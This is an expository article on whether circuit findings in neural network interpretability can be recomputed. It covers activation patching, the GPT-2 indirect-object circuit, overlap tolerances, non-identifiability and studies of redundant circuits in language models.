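# Reproducibility of circuit findings in neural network interpretability

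## What a circuit claim is, and what it means to recompute it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. The explanation is often a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers who study the reproducibility of circuit findings ask whether an independent party, given the same network, would recover the same circuit within a tolerance stated in advance.

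Whether a circuit can be recomputed matters most when someone other than its discoverer has to rely on it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how those systems reach their decisions. A circuit could be part of that documentation, but Mahale argues that the filing would be useful only if a second analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would file something compatible.

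We need to define what counts as recomputing a circuit and how far two results may differ and still agree. Both definitions depend on how researchers extract a circuit from a network.

### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and the network updates it layer by layer. Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, so that a head at the end of a sentence can fetch a name from the beginning. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds read the stream and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI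 from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's heads have added their output. Since every update is an addition, the input to any component is the sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier components wrote. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) An analyst can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input.

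Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Mahale counts 32,491 edges, including edges from the token embeddings and edges to the output. Of these, 31,320 end at heads, 1,014 at MLP blocks and 157 at the output. Heads receive most of the edges because each head reads the stream at three separate inputs. The query and the key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. An analyst who merged the three inputs would count 11,611 edges in the same network. The edge list is therefore partly a convention, and two circuits are comparable only if both analysts drew the graph the same way.

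Attention heads and MLP blocks are only one way to decompose a model. Some researchers instead trace circuits through learned features, often for a single prompt rather than a whole task. The definitions below also apply to that work, although the nodes are different.

### Activation patching

In indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in the field, a network should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which is the network's logit (its raw score) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".

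Activation patching measures how much of that preference depends on a given component. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it, the procedure takes three runs. The analyst first runs the clean prompt and stores the activation, or output, of every component. Next comes a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. For IOI this can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and no answer stands out. In the third run the analyst feeds in the clean prompt again, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The score of component $e$ on prompt $x$ is the resulting drop in the chosen metric $M$:

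$$s_e(x) = M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with } e \text{ patched}).$$

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.9, the component scores 0.6 on that prompt.

An analyst can also do the swap in reverse, restoring one clean activation in a corrupted run and measuring how much of the behaviour returns. This tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, whereas corrupting a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ, for instance when a second component does the same job. Path patching applies the swap to a single edge, replacing what one component sends to one other component and leaving the sender's remaining outputs unchanged.

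### The original IOI circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to find a circuit that later papers often revisit. They proposed that GPT-2 small follows a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They then looked for the heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output and working backwards.

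Patching the direct path from each head to the output identified three Name Mover Heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it. Four S-Inhibition Heads feed into the Name Movers' queries and make them attend less to the repeated name ("S" stands for subject, here John). Earlier in the circuit, Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads detect the repetition, and the Induction Heads rely on Previous Token Heads. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, and the team could only speculate about why.

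The last class came as a surprise. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They kept eight of these as Backup Name Mover Heads and acknowledged that they chose them arbitrarily, taking the heads that belonged to no other class and whose effect exceeded 2%. They add that the exact choice makes no significant difference to the circuit's behaviour. It does affect which heads are listed, so a second analyst using a 3% cut-off might have published a different list.

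The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The abstract on the ICLR conference page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28, so comparisons with "the IOI circuit" need to specify the version. To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The full network has a mean logit difference of 3.56 over many IOI sentences. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, achieving 87% of the network's performance.

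The team reported some limits of the claim in the paper itself. They intervened only on attention heads, although knocking out every MLP block after the first left the network unable to do the task. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and checked whether the two still behaved alike. When they searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, almost as much as the original effect.

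### A discovery pipeline, step by step

Finding the IOI circuit took many rounds of patching and considerable judgement. Later methods automate the search. A typical pipeline for circuit discovery has five steps.

1. The analyst assembles pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. For IOI this is easy: the original generator fills 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100. For other behaviours it is not, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a paper that introduces a software toolkit, blame the difficulty of building well-formed pairs for keeping circuit discovery largely confined to a few canonical tasks.
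2. The program scores every edge on every pair. Exact patching needs two forward passes per edge and prompt, which for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small comes to about 6.5 million. Edge attribution patching replaces this with an estimate, $s_e(x) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e} \cdot (h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}})$: how much the activation on the edge changes, times how sensitive the metric is to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass then score all edges at once.
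3. The program averages each edge's scores over the prompts.
4. A selection rule turns averages into a circuit. It may keep the 200 highest-scoring edges, or all edges above a threshold. Another method, ACDC, does without a ranking: it works back from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the metric by less than a set amount.
5. The analyst checks faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing what is left with the full network.

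The faithfulness check also depends on the analyst's choices. Ablation can mean setting an activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input, and Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the type of ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods. Some analysts keep only the selected edges active, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component the circuit touches, which leaves a much larger graph. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in their experiments on copying tasks.

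*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, ICML 2026) treats the whole sequence as a statistical estimate. The average in step 3 estimates the edge's mean score over all prompts of the same kind, which nobody observes. The analyst has only a finite sample of these prompts, and the selection rule turns small differences in averages into the presence or absence of an edge. On this view, a published circuit depends on the network, the prompts and the settings. A specification is one complete set of choices (data, ablation, discovery method, metric, threshold and seed).

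### Four tests that go by the name of reproduction

A second party can recompute a circuit in several ways, and papers use "reproduce", "replicate" and "stable" for all of them.

The weakest test is to rerun the same code on the same data with the same settings. A rerun can expose missing files, undocumented settings and broken software. For example, Mahale found that one of the seven discovery objectives documented in a published library crashed on the library's own standard task. Numerical differences between machines can also make two runs give different results. But a rerun repeats every choice the first analyst made, so its success is no evidence that those choices were harmless.

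Drawing fresh data means changing the prompts but keeping the method. The analyst generates new sentences from the same templates, or resamples the old ones with replacement (the bootstrap), then repeats the entire search. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each combination of network and task. They use "variance" for the resulting spread and "robustness" for sensitivity to the method. The two are easy to confuse. In Mahale's study, changing the random seed amounts to drawing fresh data, because the seed determines which prompts enter the sample.

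Another kind of check tests an existing circuit on new prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) discovered circuits on 100 prompts per task and measured their accuracy on 100 more from the same distribution. Good accuracy on the second set means that the circuit generalises, but a new search on that set might still return different edges.

In a reanalysis, the second party makes its own choices wherever more than one is defensible, for example by using a different ablation, metric or cut-off. "Defensible" is vague, so Mahale counts a setting as defensible only if a published implementation already uses it.

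The remaining test is to look for a similar circuit in another model. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of the larger GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, though not all of them attended to the two names. Finding nothing similar would not have undermined the claim about GPT-2 small, since two networks may well solve the same task differently.

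"Reproduce" has another meaning in some papers that present new discovery methods. One question in *IBCircuit* (2026) is whether the new method can "reproduce" circuits from earlier work, including the IOI circuit. This tests the method, using the published circuit as the reference. A mismatch could come from an error in either one.

A third party such as an auditor needs a reanalysis that includes fresh data. The auditor has the same network, so evidence from other models is not enough, and an independent auditor will bring different prompts, a different library and different working habits. Following the first analyst's full specification would confirm that the procedure yields the circuit, but the auditor wants to know whether the result is due to the network or to the procedure. For the same reason, a stability score on its own is of little use to a reader. The stability criterion of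 Barez and colleagues covers random seeds, hyperparameters and paraphrased prompts, and a finding can hold up when one of these is changed but fail when another is.

### What a tolerance can apply to

Analysts estimate a circuit from a sample, so requiring a recomputation to produce an identical edge list would be too strict. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand which quantities to compare and how large a difference to accept.

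The most literal option is to compare edges. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose two analysts each report a circuit of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, and 100 edges appear in both. The union has 300 edges, so the intersection over union is 1/3, even though each circuit contains half of the other's edges.

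To judge that figure one needs to know what chance would give. If someone draws two sets of $k$ edges at random from a graph with $N$ edges, each edge of one set has probability $k/N$ of lying in the other. The sets then share $k^2/N$ edges on average and their union holds about $2k - k^2/N$, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

With $k = 200$ and $N = 32{,}491$ this is about 0.003, or between one and two shared edges. The two analysts' overlap is more than a hundred times higher than chance, but beating chance is very easy in so large a graph. Their overlap is still far below 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for reporting a circuit as stable under resampling. At this size, an overlap of 0.8 would take 178 shared edges.

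The overlap also falls when circuits differ in size. A 100-edge circuit that lies inside a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.5. Edge scores and head scores are not directly comparable, because there are far fewer heads and random sets of heads therefore overlap more. Two random sets of 26 out of 144 heads would have an overlap of about 0.1.

A tolerance on faithfulness compares how well each circuit reproduces the network, regardless of which edges it contains. Suppose that, of 1,000 IOI prompts, the first analyst's circuit chooses the same name as the full network on 870 and the second analyst's on 860. If the parties had agreed to accept a gap of five percentage points, the two circuits would pass, though they would fail any edge tolerance stricter than 1/3. Wang and colleagues similarly compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that kept 13 of those heads, leaving out the backup heads,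 the negative heads and a few others. The two circuits had comparable faithfulness but a head overlap of one half.

This can happen because networks contain redundancy. Wang and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an imaginary network that runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, but they share no edges. Two circuits could also share 190 of their 200 edges and behave very differently, if one lacks an edge that everything else depends on.

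Two circuits can be equally faithful to the network and still behave differently. The circuits in the example differ from the network on 130 and 140 of the 1,000 prompts. If these are nearly the same prompts, the circuits may give different names on as few as 10; if the sets do not overlap, they give different names on 270. A tolerance on the number of prompts where the circuits disagree distinguishes the two cases. Méloux and colleagues measure circuit error as the share of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the full network's, and the same measure can be used to compare two circuits. Comparing average logit differences is even more forgiving, because an excess on one prompt can cancel a shortfall on another.

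Finally, the parties can compare each analyst's stated conclusion, which is closest to what a regulator would read. Mahale fixed rules in advance, in code, that turn any circuit into a short structured statement, for instance that the behaviour arises mainly in the late layers and involves few components. He then calculated what share of all specifications leads to the most common statement. At a tolerance of $\alpha$, that share must be at least $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.2$ requires four in five specifications to agree. How demanding this is depends on how the statements are worded. Two circuits with no edges in common can both yield "mainly late layers", and a circuit on the border between two categories can yield a different statement after losing one edge.

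Researchers disagree about what it means when two circuits are equally faithful but have different edges. The network may have no single circuit for the task, which is called non-identifiability. The two circuits may describe the same mechanism in different ways. The difference may come from sampling error, which more prompts would reduce. Or attention heads and MLP blocks may be the wrong units for describing a circuit.

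## The view that a behaviour has no single circuit to recover

If two careful analysts report different circuits because of non-identifiability, more data cannot decide between the circuits, and care alone will not make the second circuit share enough edges with the first to fall within a set tolerance.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose a network has two attention heads, A and B, that each find the right name in an IOI prompt and pass it to a later component. That component outputs the name if it receives it from at least one head. The logit difference is 3 with one or both heads and 0 with neither.

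An analyst now prunes the network as ACDC does, deleting each component whose removal barely changes the logit difference. She deletes whichever of heads A and B she tests first, and then has to keep the other. Either resulting one-head circuit is perfectly faithful and cannot shrink further, yet the two have a Jaccard overlap of zero. More prompts would not help, because the heads behave identically on all of them. Ranking the heads by their individual effects would be worse, because patching either head in the intact network changes nothing, so both score zero and neither enters the circuit.

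Pruning order matters in real networks too. By default, ACDC visits the heads in a layer by index number, which is arbitrary. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled that order and ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 with a fixed threshold. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. Redundancy may not explain the whole difference. Each deletion changes the network in which ACDC tests the next edge, so an edge near the threshold can survive in one order but not in another.

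The Backup Name Mover Heads in the original IOI paper differ from A and B because they are mostly dormant in the undamaged network. They are an instance of the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the hydra effect. An analyst describing the undamaged network has a reason to leave them out, but no such reason to prefer A over B, since both are always active.

### Counting every explanation in a small network

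Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (ICLR 2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The team followed two strategies that together cover most work in the field. "Where-then-what" involves finding a circuit and then determining what it computes. The team ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and called it a perfect circuit if it reproduced the full network's answers. They then looked for interpretations of each perfect circuit. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, and it is valid if each neuron's activations separate into a 0 group and a 1 group that match its gate.

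"What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm, here a formula for XOR with intermediate steps, and looks for the neurons that carry out each step. The test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the algorithm and the network give the same output after corresponding swaps. For each pair, the analyst runs the algorithm on one input, records an intermediate value, and inserts it into a run on the other input. She then makes the corresponding swap in the network. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs for each intermediate variable.

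Several answers scored perfectly at every level:

| What could vary | Test | Perfect answers in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Same outputs as the full network | 85 circuits |
| The interpretation of one circuit | Every neuron matches its gate | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two candidates tried |
| The neurons and activation ranges (subspaces) that hold the algorithm | IIA of 1 | 159 mappings for the two candidates together |

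A network with six hidden neurons has more than 45,000 explanations, counting only circuits and their interpretations. Sampling error is unlikely to be the cause, because the tests covered every possible input, apart from some added noise.

Some of these explanations differ very little, however. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in a second XOR network. In one, the output neuron negates its first parent and ignores the second. In another, it fires when the first parent is 0 and the second is 1. These gates disagree only when both parents are 0, and no input produces that state under the gates assigned to the earlier neurons. The large totals therefore include interpretations that an analyst could not tell apart by running the network normally, but might be able to by forcing both parents to 0.

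As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 under what-then-where. The team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true numbers are higher. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect, and the number of valid circuits fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four. This matters for language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights. The team could not enumerate circuits in a large model, but they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They accept that the problem may fade in large language models, but argue that anyone who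 believes so should show why.

### When the mapping can be anything

In the XOR experiments, a variable corresponded to simple ranges of neuron activations. Other researchers learn the correspondence from data. They pass a layer's activations through an invertible function, the alignment map, then swap some of the resulting coordinates and convert back. If these swaps change the network's output just as the matching swaps change the algorithm's output, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm, a relation called causal abstraction. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not.

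Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, first released as a preprint, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
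- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the argument is that each layer's activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute any of the algorithm's values from them. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activations make the later layers give the algorithm's answer. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then due entirely to the map and is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

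The team also tried this on IOI with Pythia language models, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network violates its last assumption. With linear maps, IIA in the largest model came close to 100% only after training, roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

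The theorem has limited implications for circuits. The non-linear maps failed when the test prompts used names that were absent from the training prompts, so a stricter test set can expose this kind of overfitting. A list of heads and edges also involves no learned map, so the theorem does not show that the list is arbitrary. The theorem is relevant when an analyst goes on to claim that a group of heads computes a particular variable.

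### Evidence from language models

In the preprint *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for more than one circuit behind the same behaviour in Mamba-2. Mamba-2 carries a compressed summary of the text forward, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token. A gate in each head controls how strongly a token overwrites the summary, and it responds unusually strongly to boundary tokens such as the marker that opens a text. Jiang and Zhang used two rules to select the heads behind this effect. One picked heads whose gates responded to the opening marker but to no other class of token, and the other picked the most active heads.

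In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each rule selected 254 heads, about 5% of the total. The two sets shared only 13 heads, about as many as two random sets of that size would share. Yet ablating either set raised the prediction loss just after the opening marker more than ablating random heads did, by 1.70 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) for the first set and 2.40 nats for the second.

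The 13 shared heads might account for both effects, so Jiang and Zhang removed them from each set and ablated the remaining heads. They did this for two kinds of token in each of two models. In all four comparisons, at least one of the reduced sets still had a clear effect, but both did in only one comparison.

These results are weaker evidence for alternative circuits than they may seem. In the example with heads A and B, ablating one head does no harm because the other suffices. In Mamba-2, ablating either set does harm, as expected if both belonged to one large circuit. The experiment does show that a single selection rule can miss many of the components involved. The authors saw no comparable breakdown in the older Mamba-1 or in four Pythia transformers, and suspect the cause is a gate that many channels share in Mamba-2.

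To show that a network has more than one circuit for a behaviour, researchers have to find different circuits that each work alone. Chen and colleagues search for what they call sheaves, subgraphs that must perform the task with every other edge set to zero. Their method trains an on/off switch for each edge, rewarding accuracy and sparsity. After finding one sheaf, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

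On IOI in GPT-2, this produced two sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges (an overlap of 4.1%), while about 46 would be expected by chance. Over 20 searches, the average accuracy was 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in every sheaf. Pairs of sheaves for eight other benchmark tasks overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

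The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is a sum over its edges. A large network has so many possible subsets of edges that some very different subsets must have nearly the same sum. If pruning moves each logit by at most $\delta$, the leading answer's original lead $\gamma$ shrinks by at most $2\delta$, so the prediction stays the same whenever $\gamma > 2\delta$. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and treats the network as locally linear. It shows that such pairs of circuits exist in this simplified model, but not that real networks rely on them.

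The two IOI sheaves may be less separate than their small overlap suggests. If they were independent, the second should still work after the first is removed. But deleting the first sheaf's edges reduced accuracy to 46%, close to guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. Either the shared edges are essential or the rest of the network interferes with the second sheaf.

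Other results in the paper suggest that the shared edges are important. The 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves are enough to solve over 90% of the prompts. Three edges alone solve 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP block, then to a late attention head, and then to the output. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

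They still deny that these edges form an essential core. Deleting any one of them from the full network lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, although deleting any two lowers it to about 31%. They also split IOI into two tasks according to the order of the names, and the search found good circuits for each without the three edges. But the split makes the task easier because the answer is always in the same position within each half, so a circuit could, for example, copy the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. On the undivided task, the sheaves differ in most of their edges but seem to share a small core.

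### A search that found no replacement

If a behaviour has many separate circuits, removing one should leave others to find. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested this directly in another preprint, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied how four models, GPT-2 small and three with three to four billion parameters, choose between a person and a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, whereas "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. They used a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations. In each model, they took the smallest circuit they found with at least 85% faithfulness.

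They then deleted that circuit and repeated the search. The best replacement had a faithfulness below 0.05% in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best circuit in what remained reached between 1.6% and 5.6%. Deleting other important connections did much less damage. The team tried many sets of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, and even the most damaging left faithfulness at 58%. Searches on three different samples of prompts also gave similar results, with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0.

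This is good evidence against a compact and entirely separate backup, at least for this task and method. It is weaker evidence against alternatives that share some edges with the original. The link from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important connections in these circuits, and removing it would disable any two routes that both begin there. That link is also one of the three edges that Chen's team found indispensable on undivided IOI. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both are consistent with a network whose circuits share a few connections and can differ elsewhere. Punzo and colleagues do not rule out redundancy spread over many edges or claim to have found the only circuit for animacy.

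### What the replies cost

One reply is to add criteria until a single circuit is left. The obvious criterion is sparsity, which means preferring the smallest circuit, but it did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Nor can sparsity decide between heads A and B, since each circuit has only one head.

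A completeness criterion handles that case better. The analyst removes the same components from the circuit and from the full network and compares the results, which is the harder test that the original IOI circuit partly failed. The circuit that contains only A fails, because without A the network still works and the circuit does not. Only the circuit with both heads passes. But the number of removals to check doubles with every component, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

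Analysts can also require the circuit to match more of the network's output. Chen and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning, another method that trains a switch for each edge. When the circuits only had to prefer the right name, the two least similar had an overlap of 0.064. When they had to match the network's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34. The circuits also grew from 320 edges to 499 on average, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the additional edges serve the general output more than the task. Each added criterion also needs its own justification, or analysts will agree only because they adopted the same convention. Sutter and colleagues, for example, lean towards linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify the preference.

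An analyst can also report a circuit that predicts the behaviour and allows some control over it, without claiming that it is the only one. As a quick check on whether a stronger claim is warranted, Jiang and Zhang propose selecting the components again by a different rule, then ablating the parts that the two selections do not share. The weaker claim may be enough for many engineering purposes. It is less useful to an auditor, because finding a circuit that does not use an applicant's sex, for instance, does not rule out a second route that does. Control can also fail, as when someone reads that head A produces the behaviour, disables that head and finds that nothing has changed.

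The remaining possibility is to accept that a behaviour has a set of explanations and report the set. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A second analyst would then succeed by finding any member of the set. However, the full set is hard to determine. Even a network with only six hidden neurons had tens of thousands of members, and in GPT-2 an analyst can only sample them, with results that depend on the search method and on how strongly it penalises overlap. Without independent limits on membership, almost any faithful circuit would count as a successful recomputation. The set would be easier to handle if many of its members were different descriptions of one mechanism.

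## The view that different circuits describe one mechanism

Two circuits can have different edges even when the network performs the task in only one way. Suppose one head's output reaches a later head both directly and through an MLP block, and either path alone carries enough information. ACDC will remove one path and keep the other, and a small difference in the prompts can change which one it keeps. In a June 2026 preprint, Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that discovery methods therefore sample from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. If they are right, a second analyst who reports different edges may still have found the same mechanism.

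*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a similar explanation for circuits in language models that rate text. In some larger models, circuits for different rating tasks shared many components but fewer edges, which the paper attributes to many equivalent pathways. But different tasks may also use different mechanisms. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment in which the task stays the same.

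### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou's team varied only how common the words in the prompt were. In their main task, literal sequence copying, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which it should produce the target word. This rule is the same for rare and common words.

They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' training text is public, so the team could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each model and condition, they generated three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. They used one pruning threshold per model, chosen on the control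 condition, so differences between bands could not come from different thresholds.

The table gives average edge overlaps, and the share of prompts on which a circuit alone predicts the target.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
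| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The smallest model is a poor test case because even the full network copies only 30% to 67% of targets correctly, depending on the band. The other models copy at least 92.9% correctly.

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But most of the disagreement appears even within a single band, when the team only drew new prompts. An analyst with one circuit per band might have mistaken this variation for a difference in how the network handles rare and common words. None of the average overlaps reaches the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit.

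### Testing each circuit on the other conditions

If each band had its own mechanism, a circuit from one band should do badly on the others. A cross-condition transfer test checks this by running the circuit on prompts from a condition that was not used to find it. On average, accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed between different prompt sets from the same band, staying between 0.990 and 1.017 times its value on the original set.

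Circuits lost more accuracy when transferred from common to rare words than the averages show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two bands of more common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits from the rarer bands averaged about 83% on their own words. In the 1B model, the loss was about nine points. Transfer from rare to common words worked well. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others. This is plausible, but a second party applying an agreed five-point tolerance on accuracy would still reject some of these pairs.

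The team also tested whether the edges that differ are tuned to their own band. They define the universal core as the edges selected in all five conditions, and band-specific edges as those selected in only one. They then added a band's specific edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

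A value of 100% means that the edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0% means that they help only their own. The value was 81% for the smallest model and 93% to 97% for the rest. In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, while random edges raised it by one point.

This test may not be independent of the comparison of whole circuits. In every model, adding the edges raises accuracy on their own condition by as much as the gap between the core and the full circuit, to within 0.1 points. But the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The matching figures suggest that the team actually added every edge in the band's circuit that is outside the core.

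A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the home condition remained, and it was significant in all five models. The team attributes it to replacing ablated activations with values from corrupted prompts, because it vanished when they set those activations to zero instead. However, zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage could hardly have appeared in them. With average activations, the advantage was not significant in any model, but it grew to between five and seven points in the three largest. A modest real advantage on the home condition is therefore still possible.

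The circuits also differ in which prompts they get wrong. In models above 70M parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, which is about what chance would give. Two circuits that are each 88% accurate, with unrelated errors, would agree on 79% of prompts, and two that are each 96% accurate would agree on 92%. After correction for chance, agreement was near zero for same-band pairs and between 0.15 and 0.27 for pairs from different bands. The team concludes that errors vary from one extraction to the next, and circuits from more widely varied specifications also agree little on individual examples. The circuits are interchangeable in average accuracy, but a tolerance on individual prompts would be much harder to meet.

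### The core that most circuits share

The universal core is smaller in larger models, and on its own it keeps 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 160M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict if ACDC chooses among redundant paths, because it will sometimes drop a useful edge and keep an equivalent one.

The team therefore relaxed the rule to three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M parameters, this majority core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose from 12% with the universal core to about 88% with the majority core.

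Two further results suggest that the shared edges are important to the task. The first comes from EAP-IG, the gradient-averaging variant of edge attribution patching. The team ranked all edges by EAP-IG score and kept the same number of top edges as the ACDC circuit contains. This excluded 59% to 84% of band-specific edges, compared with 20% to 32% of universal ones. Band-specific edges thus tend to be borderline cases, which small changes in the prompts could easily add to the circuit or remove from it.

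The universal core also contains a known copying mechanism. A previous-token head marks each word with the word before it, and an induction head uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the core.

Removing a circuit from the full network also destroyed the behaviour, with accuracy falling to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. This is evidence against complete, independent backups like heads A and B. As with IOI and animacy, the circuits more likely share some indispensable edges and differ elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, leave open whether the network has several independent pathways, because answering that would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

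### Why extra edges make a circuit look better

The transfer results depend on how the analyst tests a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges active, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of their source components. In the 1.4B model, an early attention head can feed hundreds of later components, so under source-level evaluation, selecting one of its edges can also keep hundreds of unselected ones active. If ACDC deleted one of two redundant paths, source-level evaluation may restore it.

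Switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the 1.4B model's universal core by 85 points, from 12% to about 97%. The 70M model's core gained 22 points. The core is incomplete by design, whereas the full circuit of the 1.4B model already scores 88% at edge level and so has little room to improve.

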